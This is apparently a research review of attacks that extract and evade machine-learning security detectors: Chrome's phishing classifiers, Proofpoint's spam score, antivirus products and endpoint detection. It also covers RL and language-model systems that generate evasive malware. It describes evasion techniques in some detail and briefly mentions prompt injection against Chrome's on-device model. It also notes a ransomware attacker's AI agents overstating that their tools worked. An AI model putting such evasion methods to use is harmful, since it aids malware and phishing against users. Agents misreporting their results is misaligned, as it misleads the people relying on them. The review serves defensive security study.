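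None of the three sources gives a success rate against the live filter, so the attack can't be compared with the success rate of about 84% for Cylance. They also don't report how many emails the researchers tested on the real filter, how far the scores rose, how many messages reached an inbox, or how closely the copy's predictions matched the real scores. A better score doesn't necessarily mean delivery. In the two-word example, the filter would still block an email whose score rose from 380 to 440.

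Some evidence suggests that the attack affected Proofpoint's live system. Submissions to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix were supposed to be attacks on production systems, and Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) says that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted the attacks behind the matrix as effective against such systems. However, Pearce was working for Microsoft by 2021, so this vetting may not have been fully independent.

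Proofpoint said in its advisory that the score the researchers copied, mlxlogscore, was an interim value inside MLX, one of its spam engines, and that the product did not use it directly to block spam. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the finding. Even if its description is accurate, an interim value can affect the final one, and the researchers chose this score because it was correlated with the others. Raising it probably made an email less likely to count as spam, but by an unknown amount.

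MLX was also only part of the product. Proofpoint says the great majority of its customers also ran a second spam engine that continually adjusted its scoring separately for each recipient. A copy trained on one batch of scores would predict that engine's scores poorly. MLX also did not look for malware. If an attacker attached invoice.exe to a well-worded email, the wording might help the message get past the spam engine, but the attachment would still have to pass Proofpoint's malware checks.

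The work therefore showed that outsiders could imitate one score in one spam engine well enough to raise that score on the live system, but not that their emails could get past the complete product. To test this, the researchers would have needed to send pairs of malicious emails, one with the score-raising words and one without, through a fully configured filter and count how many of each arrived.

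The result is even weaker evidence about the filter that Proofpoint sells now. Proofpoint (2026) says that its detection models analyse information about the sender, the content of the message, and any links and the pages behind them. A copy trained only on words would miss much of this. The company keeps its training methods secret to protect its detection techniques, but Pearce and Landers did not need to know how the model they copied was trained.

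## How were the phishing detectors inside Chrome extracted and evaded?

Chrome's phishing detector is easier to study than Proofpoint's filter, which outsiders had to study by sending it emails and working backwards from the scores. Chrome's detector is a *client-side model*, which runs on the user's own machine, and much of the surrounding code is public in Chromium, the open-source browser from which Google builds Chrome. Most of the research uses Chromium, but the results seem to apply to Chrome as well. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) visited 100 phishing pages with both browsers and got identical classifications.

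Chrome's first defence against phishing is a blocklist of addresses that Google already knows to be malicious. A fake bank page that went up an hour ago is unlikely to be on the list, so the detector examines the page itself. It scores the page from 0 to 1, and a higher score means phishing is more likely. For years the threshold was 0.5.

### 2,130 rules

In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues recovered most of the phishing detector that Chrome then used. They ran Chromium under a debugger, which pauses a program and shows what is in its memory. By comparing the steps the browser took on a phishing page and on a legitimate one, they found the function that computed the score. They could then read the calculation in the source code and copy the model's weights out of memory.

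The model was a *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a probability:

L = w₁ + Σ wᵢ · (vᵢ₁ · vᵢ₂ · …), for i from 2 to 2,130  
score = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ)

Here L is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds that the page is phishing. When L is 0, the odds are even and the score is 0.5. The first weight, w₁, is a constant that applies to every page. Each of the other 2,129 weights belongs to a rule with one to four features, whose values (the v's) lie between 0 and 1.

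A rule multiplies its features together, so it affects a page's score only if all of them are present. One rule, with a weight of 2.00, multiplied whether the page had a password box by the share of its links that were encrypted. It added 2.00 to the score of a page with a password box and only encrypted links, 1.00 if half the links were encrypted, and 0 if there was no password box.

The features came from the page's address, its structure, and phrases of up to five words in its text. Each rule had a weight, which made a page look more like phishing if positive and safer if negative. An attacker had to know which features the rules referred to in order to exploit them, but Google had replaced the features with hashes.

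### Guessing the hashed features

Google had used SHA-256, a standard hash function. An attacker can't practically reverse a hash but can hash a guess and look for a match, as the researchers did with a game's text in the Cylance case.

Chrome's features were easier to guess because the source code revealed their format. Every phrase feature, for example, consisted of the same label followed by lower-case words. Fourteen features appeared in the code in full. To guess the other 995, Liang and colleagues hashed entries from large collections of web addresses and ordinary text.

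| Kind of feature | Total | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written out in the code | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Parts of addresses and names of linked sites | 563 | 426 | 75.7% |
| Words and phrases on the page | 432 | 375 | 86.8% |
| All features | 1,009 | 815 | 80.8% |

The work needed little computing power. A list of about 8,000 domain endings, such as "com", yielded 69 features in roughly five minutes on a desktop computer. Text in seven languages yielded 292 phrases in under nine hours. Trying combinations of letters yielded 281 phrases in about 16 hours, many of which had also been found using the text. Chromium also contained a quick filter for selecting which words to consider, and the researchers used it to discard useless guesses.

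With these features, the researchers could read 1,807 of the 2,130 rules in full (84.8%) and another 196 in part. The other 127 stayed hidden. These gaps mattered little to an attacker, who needs only a few strong rules, and the researchers had fully recovered 77 of the 100 rules that did most to make a page look safe.

Longer phrases would have made blind guessing impractical, but Liang and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead take phrases from real web pages, where only a limited number occur, however long they are.

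### Six terms on a fake bank page

One test page imitated Chase Bank's login page. The detector gave it a score of 0.9986, and Chrome blocked it. The researchers then added six terms that the detector's rules treated as signs of a legitimate page. The score fell to 0.2784, and Chrome displayed the page normally.

The change is easier to follow in log-odds. The original score corresponds to ln(0.9986/0.0014), or about 6.57, and the new one to ln(0.2784/0.7216), or about −0.95. The six terms therefore took about 7.52 off the total, an average of 1.25 each. The real terms probably had different weights, but if each had contributed the same amount, the score would have changed like this:

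| Terms added | Log-odds | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.57 | 0.999 | Blocked |
| 1 | 5.32 | 0.995 | Blocked |
| 2 | 4.06 | 0.983 | Blocked |
| 3 | 2.81 | 0.943 | Blocked |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.826 | Blocked |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.575 | Blocked |
| 6 | −0.95 | 0.278 | Displayed |

After three terms, the score has barely moved, although the attacker is nearly halfway to evading the detector. An attacker who watched only the score might give up at that point, but one who knows the weights can calculate in advance how many terms the page needs.

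The researchers also evaded the detector by disguising four suspicious terms on the same page, for example by changing a word from singular to plural. This lowered the score to 0.4591 (log-odds of about −0.16), just below the detection threshold.

The researchers tried both methods on 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public collection of reported phishing sites, and each method got all 100 past the detector. Adding only features of the page's structure took 2.2 additions on average and never more than six. Adding only terms took 3.7 on average and up to 17. Google's developers had argued that evasion would be limited or difficult, because a disguised page would no longer work or look like the site it imitated. Text in the same colour as the background avoids this problem, since the detector reads it and the victim doesn't see it.

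The researchers tested the real product by putting the pages with added features on their own web server and opening them in Chrome 45, the latest version at the time. But the pages were at new addresses, so the blocklist could not have caught them. A real phishing site that stayed up for several days might have been added to the blocklist even if the detector never flagged it.

### Attacks with less knowledge

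In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020), Lei, Chen and colleagues identified two weaknesses in the 2016 attack: its changes could damage a page's appearance or stop the page working, and the attacker had to know almost everything about the model. They tried to avoid both problems in their own attack on the detector in Chromium 72.

They also guessed more of the unknown features in less time, recovering 878 of the 995 in about 12 hours, while the earlier team had recovered 801 in about 26 hours. Much of the gain came from taking guesses from real web pages, which included terms missing from ordinary text collections, such as those containing numbers.

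The researchers then compared three attackers. The first knew the rules and their weights, so it could choose whichever change lowered the score most. The second knew the rules but not the weights, which was realistic because Google retrained the model daily. It removed every suspicious feature it could and then tried adding favourable ones. The third knew neither and could see only the score. It altered parts of the page one after another, for instance by putting an invisible character inside a word. If that wasn't enough, it added invisible elements copied from legitimate sites and undid any batch that failed to lower the score.

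All three attackers got all 305 test pages past the detector, in under a second per page on average. Screenshots taken before and after the changes were identical, pixel for pixel. The third attacker only had to alter existing parts on 298 pages, but needed between 543 and 1,032 additions on each of the other seven.

Page changes made to evade Chrome's detector sometimes also evaded Bitdefender's TrafficLight, a browser extension that does part of its analysis in the cloud. TrafficLight had detected 32 of the 305 pages in their original form, and the researchers tested it on the altered versions of those 32.

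| What the attacker knew | Features changed per page* | Passed Chromium's detector | Passed TrafficLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 1.7 | 305 of 305 | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 6.9 | 305 of 305 | 16 of 32 |
| Score only | 7.5 | 305 of 305 | 26 of 32 |

*Average for pages that originally scored from 0.9 to just under 1. The last figure leaves out the invisible additions.

The best-informed attacker, who knew the weights of Chrome's model, did worst against TrafficLight. That attacker made only one or two changes aimed at that model, and these had no effect on a different one. The attacker who saw only the score had to change more of the page, and some of those changes presumably removed evidence that TrafficLight also used. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 32 pages.

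The third attack still required a copy of the detector to experiment on, because Chrome doesn't show its users the detector's score. Lei and colleagues got the score by adding an instruction to Chromium that printed it.

They proposed a defence that compares each new page with recently detected phishing pages and flags close matches. It recognised all 915 altered pages in their test (three versions of each of the 305). But it works only if the detector has already caught the original or something very like it, so an attacker can avoid it by testing a new design privately and publishing only the altered version.

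### A detector that looks at the page

Google also added a detector that judges a page by its appearance, which invisible text can't fool. Chromium Blog's *Faster and more efficient phishing detection in M92* (2021) describes a check that compared a page's colours with those of known sites. To protect users' privacy, the browser sent no images to Google by default, so the check ran entirely on the user's computer. Google cut the average time for a result from 1.8 seconds to 100 milliseconds, which matters because a warning is useless once the victim has typed in a password.

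By 2023 Chrome had a more capable image classifier, a *convolutional neural network*, which finds visual patterns by combining information from small patches of a picture. Miao, Feng and colleagues extracted and attacked it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. Chrome still used the older logistic regression too, so a phishing page had to get past both models.

Chrome took a screenshot of the page, shrank it to 48 by 48 pixels, then enlarged it to 224 by 224, the size the network expected. Enlarging it did not restore the lost detail. On a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, each pixel in the small picture represented about 900 screen pixels, leaving roughly a blurred image of the page's colours and layout.

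The network produced 19 scores, one for a benign page and 18 for different types of phishing. Google had hashed the labels, but the researchers inferred from the scores of known phishing pages that each type probably corresponded to a commonly imitated brand, such as Microsoft or Netflix. Each phishing score had its own threshold, and Chrome marked a page as suspicious if any score exceeded its threshold.

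### From a tiny picture to a working page

The researchers copied the 3.05 MB model out of Chromium's memory while the browser was running. They needed its *gradients* for the attack, which show how much each score would change if a given pixel became slightly lighter or darker. But Google had shipped a compact version that could classify images but not compute gradients. It stored its values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 to save space and time.

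They therefore rebuilt the network in a fuller format, converting each stored number Q back to an ordinary one with

R = (Q − Z) · S

where Z is the stored number that stands for zero and S is a scale. With Z = 128 and S = 0.007874, for example, a stored 255 becomes almost exactly 1. The rebuilt model reached the same decisions as the original on 20 test pages.

A program then altered the 48-by-48 picture by repeatedly adjusting pixels in whichever direction widened the gap between the benign score and the highest phishing score. It gave priority to pixels that affected the network's scores but that a person was unlikely to notice. At first, it could brighten the least noticeable pixels by at most 3 steps or darken them by at most 6, on a scale of 0 to 255. It loosened these limits only if it stopped making progress.

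The altered picture was only a thumbnail, so the researchers needed a full-size page that Chrome would shrink into exactly that thumbnail. Many different pages would work. Suppose that shrinking averages the pixels and the attack requires one thumbnail pixel to be 6 steps darker. The researchers could darken all 900 screen pixels behind it by 6, or 100 of them by 54, but the second option would leave a visible smudge. They used an optimisation program to spread the changes thinly, and confined each one to an oval so that it looked like a stain on the monitor. They laid the changes over the phishing page as a mostly transparent picture that didn't interfere with typing or clicking.

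The researchers collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier detected, including imitations of PayPal, Outlook and Netflix. After the changes, all 135 evaded it. Preparing a page took 10.7 minutes on average on a laptop-class processor. Twenty of the pages also had to evade the old logistic regression model, and they did so with invisible terms, a method that still worked seven years after the first paper used it in 2016.

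### Would a victim notice?

To test whether people could see the changes, Miao and colleagues recruited 23 computer science students from their own university. Each student viewed up to 100 pages, half altered, for five seconds each, and had to mark anything that looked abnormal. The students correctly identified 286 of 842 altered pages (34.0%) and wrongly marked 284 of 858 unaltered ones (33.1%).

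The two rates are so close that the students seem to have been mostly guessing. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because an answer on an altered page counted as correct only if the student marked a changed area and no unchanged one. A student who sensed a problem but marked the wrong place counted as fooled. On the other hand, the students were looking for flaws, unlike someone trying to log in to Netflix. The study didn't test whether anyone would have entered a password.

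### What the 2023 test left out

The researchers kept their altered pages on a local server so that nobody else could obtain them. Chrome doesn't classify pages at local addresses, so they removed that restriction from Chromium's source code and tested the modified browser. The change didn't affect the model, and the same pages would probably have evaded detection in an unmodified browser. But the test didn't account for what Google might have learned from its crawlers or user reports if the pages had been on the public web.

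It is also unclear how much the local model decided by itself. According to Miao and colleagues, when the logistic regression flagged a page, Chrome reported it to Google and blocked it only if Google confirmed the suspicion. Pourmohamad and colleagues describe a browser that showed a warning immediately while sending the report. In either design, a page that fools the local model produces no report, so nothing prompts the server to check it.

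Neither the 2016 paper nor the 2023 one found criminals using its method.

### The recommended cure

The 2016 paper ended by recommending deep learning as a defence. It argued that a deep network mixes its inputs through so many layers that nobody can tell what its internal features mean, so an attacker who extracted the model would not know which part of the page to change. Three of the researchers who wrote it also worked on the 2023 paper, in which the group evaded Google's image classifier, a network with 55 hidden layers, on every page they tried.

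The argument failed because the attacker doesn't need to understand the features. The gradients show in which direction to change each pixel, whatever the intermediate layers represent. There were warnings at the time, and the 2016 paper itself cites earlier work in which attackers with limited knowledge had evaded neural networks.

The authors had proposed a network that would read a page's code, but Google built one that looked at pictures. The attack also became harder. The researchers had to rebuild a model, solve an optimisation problem and wait about ten minutes per page, instead of adding a few words. This might deter a casual phisher, but a program can do all of it and only has to be written once.

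Miao and colleagues tested two defences of their own. The first was *adversarial training*, which retrains a model on examples of the attack. After they retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages, it detected all of the remaining 85. The second defence smoothed the screenshot before classification to blur away small changes, and the classifier then detected 92 of the 135 altered pages (68.1%).

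Both results come from pages made to fool the old model. A real attacker would extract the new version and run the attack again, but the researchers didn't try this. They also didn't report how often the improved classifiers flagged legitimate pages. The results show that Google could have stopped these particular pages with little effort by retraining on 50 examples, which is useful if most attackers reuse someone else's work, but they don't show that retraining made the classifier robust.

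### How much phishing did Chrome catch anyway?

All the success rates so far are for phishing pages that the detector would otherwise have caught. It missed most phishing pages even without these attacks. Of the 3,000 phishing sites that Lei and colleagues started with, it detected 305, or about 10%.

Pourmohamad and colleagues followed Chrome's client-side protection for three years and reported a detection rate of 14%, but their paper is inconsistent about what this figure measures. In the abstract, it is the rate for the client-side protection in general. According to one passage, Chrome classified 66% of 300 known phishing sites in May 2020 and recognised 14% of those as phishing, which would be about 28 sites, or 9% of the total. Another passage seems to give 14% as the rate for the newest version of the older, text-based model, and a chart shows a rate of only 4% for May 2020. All of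 these figures are low, and none measures the image classifier separately.

Chrome never classified 34% of the sites, and a better model would not have solved this problem. In 37% of these cases, the browser failed to load the model. In others, Chrome gave up because extracting the page's features took longer than the half second allowed. The researchers confirmed that an attacker could cause this timeout deliberately by overloading a page with elements. They also write that real attackers have used such bypasses, but their main evidence is the 34%, and a model failing to load isn't evidence that the phisher intended to evade it.

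The researchers also measured whether a detection on one computer protected anyone else. They set up harmless imitation phishing sites in groups of 35 and checked which ones Google added to its blocklist. The detector contributed almost nothing to the list in May 2020, when Google added only one of 175 sites that they had visited in Chrome without reporting. When they reported sites directly, Google added 310 of 315 to the desktop list.

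The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2021, and Google acknowledged it and said it was working on improvements. By April 2023, Chrome's own detections put about half of the ordinary fake login pages on the blocklist within seven days, but only 10% within the first hour. Google added none of the 70 sites that showed no login form at first to the blocklist, and only four of the 70 that used *cloaking* (showing security crawlers a harmless page).

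A typical phisher in these years had little reason to extract Chrome's model. Most phishing pages got past the local detector without being altered, and there were easier ways to stay off the blocklist than rebuilding a neural network.

### A language model with the verdict on the server

Google's next addition was Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's computer. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) announced that Chrome 137 would use the model, first to target pages that claim the computer has a virus and urge the visitor to call a fake helpline.

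The model runs only when a page does something typical of these scams, such as trying to take control of the keyboard. Chrome then gives it the page's contents, and the model extracts information such as the page's apparent purpose. Chrome sends this information to Safe Browsing, the Google service behind the blocklist, which combines it with other information about the site and decides whether the page is a likely scam. If it is, Chrome shows a warning.

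Google kept the model on the user's computer because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, often too briefly for a crawler to find it. A model in the browser also analyzes the page that the victim is shown, which should help against cloaking.

An attacker can still study the part of this system that runs locally, but can no longer learn the final verdict from it. In 2016, a page that scored under 0.5 on the researchers' own computer would also pass on a victim's. Now a page might get past Gemini Nano and still be flagged because of other information Google's servers have about the site. The attacker could test the page against the live service, but each test would expose the page to Google.

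The server can't help if a page avoids the behaviour that triggers the local model, because it then receives no answers from the model. Bawa and colleagues name two other possible attacks that Google was still working to address. One is prompt injection, in which text on the page is written to instruct the language model. The other is "timing bypass", which they don't explain. Chrome also sends the model's answers only for users who have turned on Enhanced Protection, so everyone else benefits later, when Google adds the sites to its blocklist.

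Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* says that Enhanced Protection keeps users twice as safe from phishing and other scams as the standard setting. The difference was smaller in the April 2023 blocklist experiment, where Google blocklisted 23 of 35 sites with Enhanced Protection and 18 of 35 comparable sites with the standard setting. That experiment doesn't refute Google's figure, because it was small, predated Gemini Nano and measured only blocklisting, which is narrower than safety.

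The best recent measurement is in *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built their own scam detector, used it to find 4,042 new scam sites in October 2026, and opened each one in Chrome 150 with Enhanced Protection turned on. Chrome warned about 16.3% of the sites at first and 33.0% within seven days, although the researchers had reported every site to Google as soon as they found it. It did much better on sites that impersonated banks and card companies (44.1% at first and 69.8% within seven days) than on fraudulent online shops (12.5% and 26.7%).

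These figures cover the whole product, so they are weak evidence about Gemini Nano. A warning could have come from the blocklist, the older models or Gemini Nano, and most of the sites were not tech support scams, which Google introduced Gemini Nano to detect. The researchers also controlled Chrome with a program, and they don't say whether Gemini Nano was installed and running in that browser.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no public test of the language model alone, either on ordinary scams or on pages designed to fool it. Such a test may now be easier because Google has added a switch for the model to an experimental version of Chrome, according to TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model*. A researcher could open the same new scam pages with the model on and off and compare the number of warnings.

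## Why does putting the model on the customer's machine help attackers?

The researchers who beat Cylance and Chrome all started with a copy of the detector on their own computers. Keeping a detector off attackers' computers does not fully protect it, however, since outsiders copied part of Proofpoint's filter even though it stayed on mail servers.

The published cases are also skewed towards products that researchers can get hold of. Skylight Cyber picked Cylance partly because it was easy to download. Having the model on the customer's machine would therefore look like the common factor even if detectors on servers were just as weak.

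### What a local copy gives away

A local copy can give an attacker the model's parameters, the definitions of its features, the exact score of any input, and unlimited trials. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026) shows how much of this was available in Cortex XDR, a Palo Alto Networks product. Cortex XDR is *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, which combines models, rules and behaviour monitoring to catch intrusions. Chester, who works for SpecterOps, a company that simulates attacks for its clients, had a language model analyse the product's files.

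The language model recovered seven local detectors, and Chester published details of four:

| What the detector examines | Features | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | 22,977 | 0.88 |
| PowerShell scripts | 26,142 | 0.65 |
| JavaScript | 9,355 | 0.75 |
| VBScript | 707 | 0.27 |

Each detector is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the file and outputs a number. The product adds these numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. An attacker who knows the threshold can reverse the conversion to find the total that a file must stay under, which is about 2 for Windows programs.

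The language model also wrote a program that used Cortex's own code to measure and score files, much as Skylight Cyber had done with Cylance's scoring library. Chester doesn't report getting malware past any of the seven detectors, so this work shows that they were exposed but doesn't document a bypass.

Chester writes that his company put every major EDR product through the same process. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) describes similar work at TrustedSec on five commercial endpoint products. It reports that analysis that used to take skilled people weeks took days. Both companies sell attack simulations and benefit if customers doubt their defences. But Chester checked some of his results. When he added text from one extracted rule to a harmless program, Cortex raised the expected alert.

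*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) warns that an attacker who recovers a model from one device can use it to plan attacks on other people's devices, where the attacker sees only outputs.

### Why encryption only buys time

Even if the vendor encrypts the model, a product that runs on the customer's computer has to decrypt the model there, and the computer's owner can then copy the decrypted model from memory.

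Downloading the model again each time has the same weakness. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine point out in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) that most apps run their models with a few widely used software libraries, many of them open source. Someone with full control of a device can find the function that loads the model and record what it receives.

SafetyCore is the Android service that detects nude images so that Google Messages can blur them. Researchers found its model unencrypted among the service's files on a Pixel 6 phone and used it to design images that the detector misclassified.

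Extra layers of encryption add little protection. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined a lending app that encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package again. The researchers still found the unencrypted models in memory. A malware-detection app encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that its model used, but it had to decrypt the list to examine anything, and the researchers recovered it then.

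Hashing the features is not much better. An attacker can hash guesses and look for matches, as with Chrome's rules, so hashing protects only the features that nobody would guess.

A secure area of the phone's processor could, in principle, keep a model out of the owner's reach, though even a perfectly hidden model would still return verdicts. Sun and colleagues thought hiding models this way was impractical at the time, because 54% of the apps with local models ran them on the graphics chip, which the secure area couldn't easily use.

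Encrypting the rules delays attackers, which has some value if the vendor uses the time to fix faults, but it can also hide faults that need fixing. InfoGuard's *Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR* reports that about half of the product's decrypted behaviour rules exempted any program that mentioned a certain folder when it started. VPNCentral's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* notes that this didn't let attackers switch the product off, and that the main problem was the logic of the rules.

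Palo Alto Networks removed the broad exceptions in version 9.1 at the end of February 2026. By June, Chester had decrypted a set of version 9.1 rules and found a narrower exception, which let him copy a Windows password database without triggering a local alert.

### How many models are exposed?

The best measurements come from phone apps, most of which aren't security products. Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. Of these, 602 (41%) left the models unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them. On Google Play, 26% of such apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

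The researchers then tried to extract protected models from 82 apps while the apps were running. They got the relevant function to run in only 29, partly because some Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper reports 66%).

That rate is uncertain, since the sample was small and favoured popular models. It may understate what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers chose simple tools. The 18 successes affected 347 apps that used the same models and protection, because developers often buy the same model from the same supplier.

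This matters for identity checks because 872 of the 1,468 apps had a *liveness check*, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. One encrypted liveness model appeared in 81 apps. By contrast, the researchers found no security-critical uses among the 1,341 apps they identified as using models on a server, though they looked only for services from Google, Amazon and Baidu.

Later studies suggest the problem persisted. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes one study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Another used the automated tool DeMistify to extract and reuse models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.7%), despite encryption and deliberately obscured code.

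All these figures count models that somebody could take. They don't show how many of the models an attacker could then fool.

### Copying an antivirus engine from its verdicts

An attacker can learn a lot from an installed product without examining its internals. Yang and colleagues copied 11 antivirus products that gave only a yes or no for each file. They ran the products on their own computers, with no limit on the number of scans.

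The researchers took malware that a product detected, blanked out part of the file, and scanned it again. If the product then passed the file, the blanked part had contained something the verdict depended on. They could find a single decisive byte by repeatedly halving the search area. A file of a million bytes takes about 20 halvings, close to the 19 scans they report for each byte found.

On average, each file took 67 scans and under two seconds. If those averages are for one product, as seems likely, testing all 120,573 malicious files took about eight million scans and less than three days.

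The researchers trained a copy of each product on the results. The copies agreed with the originals on 97.4% of files, compared with 94.7% for the better of two older methods that learned from the verdicts alone. But agreement overstates how much was copied. The products were right about 91.5% of files on average, so a detector that was always right would have agreed with them on 91.5% of files without copying anything.

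When the researchers disguised the parts of each file that decided the copy's verdict, 83.8% of the malware got past the real products' file scans. Two general methods that used only the copies' verdicts got 9.4% and 20.9% of the malware through. About 92% of the 48 altered programs the researchers checked still worked. They didn't test whether behaviour monitoring or cloud analysis would have caught the programs later.

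Product updates didn't help much. Over seven months, average agreement fell from 97.5% to 95.9% for the seven products the researchers could follow, and the evasion rate fell by about seven points.

The results of this experiment may reflect signatures more than machine learning. In 93% of the malicious files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes, which looks like a signature matching a fragment of code, not a model combining thousands of features.

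Attackers can also succeed without a copy of the model. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) describes a black-box attack on five antivirus products, with success rates from 11% against Kaspersky to 71% against Microsoft's product.

### Why vendors run detection locally anyway

A laptop without an internet connection still needs protection. If invoice.exe, the password stealer from the earlier example, arrives on a USB stick, a product that relied entirely on a server would have to either let it run or block every unfamiliar program. Even with a connection, the product has to stop the program before the passwords leave the computer. As Elze puts it, a product that makes decisions on the machine needs some of its decision logic there.

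Privacy is another reason to run the model on the customer's device. SafetyCore examines people's private pictures, and a server-side version would have to send those pictures to Google. Local models also save the vendor money, because customers' devices do the computing.

The browser is better placed to detect phishing than the vendor's crawlers. *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection*, published on text/plain by a Microsoft manager who has also worked on Chrome, explains that crawling is expensive and that cloaking can hide a phishing page from crawlers but not from the victim, who has to see the fake login form.

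According to the same article, the drawback is that an attacker can download the browser and adjust the fake page until the detector no longer flags it.

Some local checks are much harder to avoid in this way. For example, Windows 11 can warn users who type their Windows password in the wrong place. Even a phisher who knows exactly how this works still needs the victim to type the password. But the warning comes late, when the first victim may already have given the password away. Microsoft can then block the site to protect other users.

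### Are private trials really private?

Vendors try not to sell business security products to criminals, but Lawfare, summarising a report from the EDR vendor SentinelOne, describes an underground economy through which criminals get them anyway. Cyber Daily adds that ransomware groups buy access from brokers or pose as legitimate companies. SentinelOne said that one group, Black Basta, had tested its attacks against products from four vendors, including SentinelOne. According to Elze, copies of these products also turn up in customer trials and on university download sites.

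Vendors sometimes see the tests attackers run against their products. Unit 42, the investigations team at Palo Alto Networks, found that an extortionist had installed the company's Cortex XDR on a virtual machine to test a tool for disabling security software. The machine was connected to the victim's network, and the investigators used the installed product to look through the attacker's files. They then identified a man they believe helped develop the tool.

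Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a similar discovery. An unexpected computer appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts. It belonged to an attacker with links to ransomware, who had built a lab to test malware against Sophos and CrowdStrike. The attacker's AI agents reported that nearly all of the finished tools worked, but the recorded test results didn't fully support this.

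These two attackers may not be typical, since a vendor can describe only the labs it discovers. A more careful attacker could disconnect the test machine, but that would also cut the product off from its cloud analysis, so the test would no longer show what a customer's connected product would do.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful?

The main cases differ in what the attackers could see and where they could run their tests:

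| Target | Saw inside the model | Saw scores | Tested on their own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofpoint | No | Yes | No |
| 11 antivirus products | No | No | Yes |

No column has a "yes" in every row, so none of these forms of access is necessary. But all the attackers could submit many inputs and learn something from each result. With Proofpoint, they had to send every test through a server, but the leaked scores made up for this. The antivirus products gave no scores, so attackers relied on a huge number of private scans instead.

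Chester could read Cortex's local rules and models, but he notes that they provide only a fraction of an EDR product's benefit, because the vendor also analyses activity remotely. An attacker who exploits a weakness in a local model may still be caught by that remote analysis.

The experiment by Lei and colleagues on Chrome's detector gives the clearest evidence of how much exposure helps. Knowing the model's weights saved attackers work but did not change the outcome, probably because even the less informed attackers had exact scores and could test as often as they liked.

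This suggests that unlimited private testing helps attackers more than reading the model does. None of these studies directly measured the advantage of private testing. Doing so would require running the same attack on one detector twice, first on a private copy and then through a server that limits and records attempts.

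## Can a trained model write malware that commercial endpoint detection misses?

Testing malware privately is tedious for a person, who has to change the malware, run it against the product, read the result and start again. Since about 2017, researchers have automated this loop with machine-learning programs that improve as they go. The first ones only altered existing malware. In 2025 researchers trained a small language model to write new malware, and about 8% of the programs it wrote got past Microsoft's endpoint product for businesses. Cheap AI agents had much higher success rates against other products in 2026, though in an easier test.

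### Altering malware that already exists

The early programs used *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) gave their program a malicious file and a set of changes that should have left the file's behaviour intact. The program made a change, submitted the file to a detector and received only the detector's classification of the file as malicious or not. It received a reward when the detector no longer classified the file as malicious. Over many rounds, it learned which sequences of changes tended to work, and it could then apply them to malware it had not been trained on.

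*MERLIN* (Quertier, Marais and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 16% of 200 test files evaded a research model that judged files without running them. That figure is probably too high, because a later team found that more than 60% of the files altered by this tool no longer worked. If the files that evaded the detector broke as often as the rest, about 6% of the test files both evaded it and still ran.

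Anderson and colleagues admitted that they couldn't guarantee the altered files would still work as malware. They also wanted defenders to train detectors on these files. When they retrained the detector on evasive ransomware, the success rate of a new attack fell from 12% to 8%.

The later team built a more careful tool, which evaded two research models more than 75% of the time and commercial antivirus products 32–48% of the time. Quertier and colleagues, most of whom worked for the French telecoms company Orange, then achieved evasion rates of 74% against EMBER and 70% against one unnamed commercial antivirus. They checked in sandboxes that the altered malware behaved as before. But the commercial product was slow to respond, so they tested only 50 files on it, 35 of which evaded detection.

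Their first learning algorithm had evaded the same antivirus only 30% of the time. Changing the algorithm more than doubled that rate, so the low rates in the early studies may have been due as much to the attackers' methods as to the strength of the detectors. All these attacks targeted file scanning, and none was tested against a product that monitors what a program does after it starts.

### Learning from the product's alerts

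Kyle Avery worked on that harder problem at Outflank, a company that sells attack tools to professional security testers. In August 2025, he presented Dante-7B at the Black Hat security conference. Dante-7B is a language model that writes programs meant to get past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR product for businesses, which does more than the Defender antivirus that comes with Windows.

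Dante writes *loaders*, programs that start another piece of malicious code, the *payload*, on the victim's computer. Avery supplied the payload, which came from Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use. It contacted the attacker's server and waited for commands. The model wrote only the loader, but the payload can't do anything until the loader starts it.

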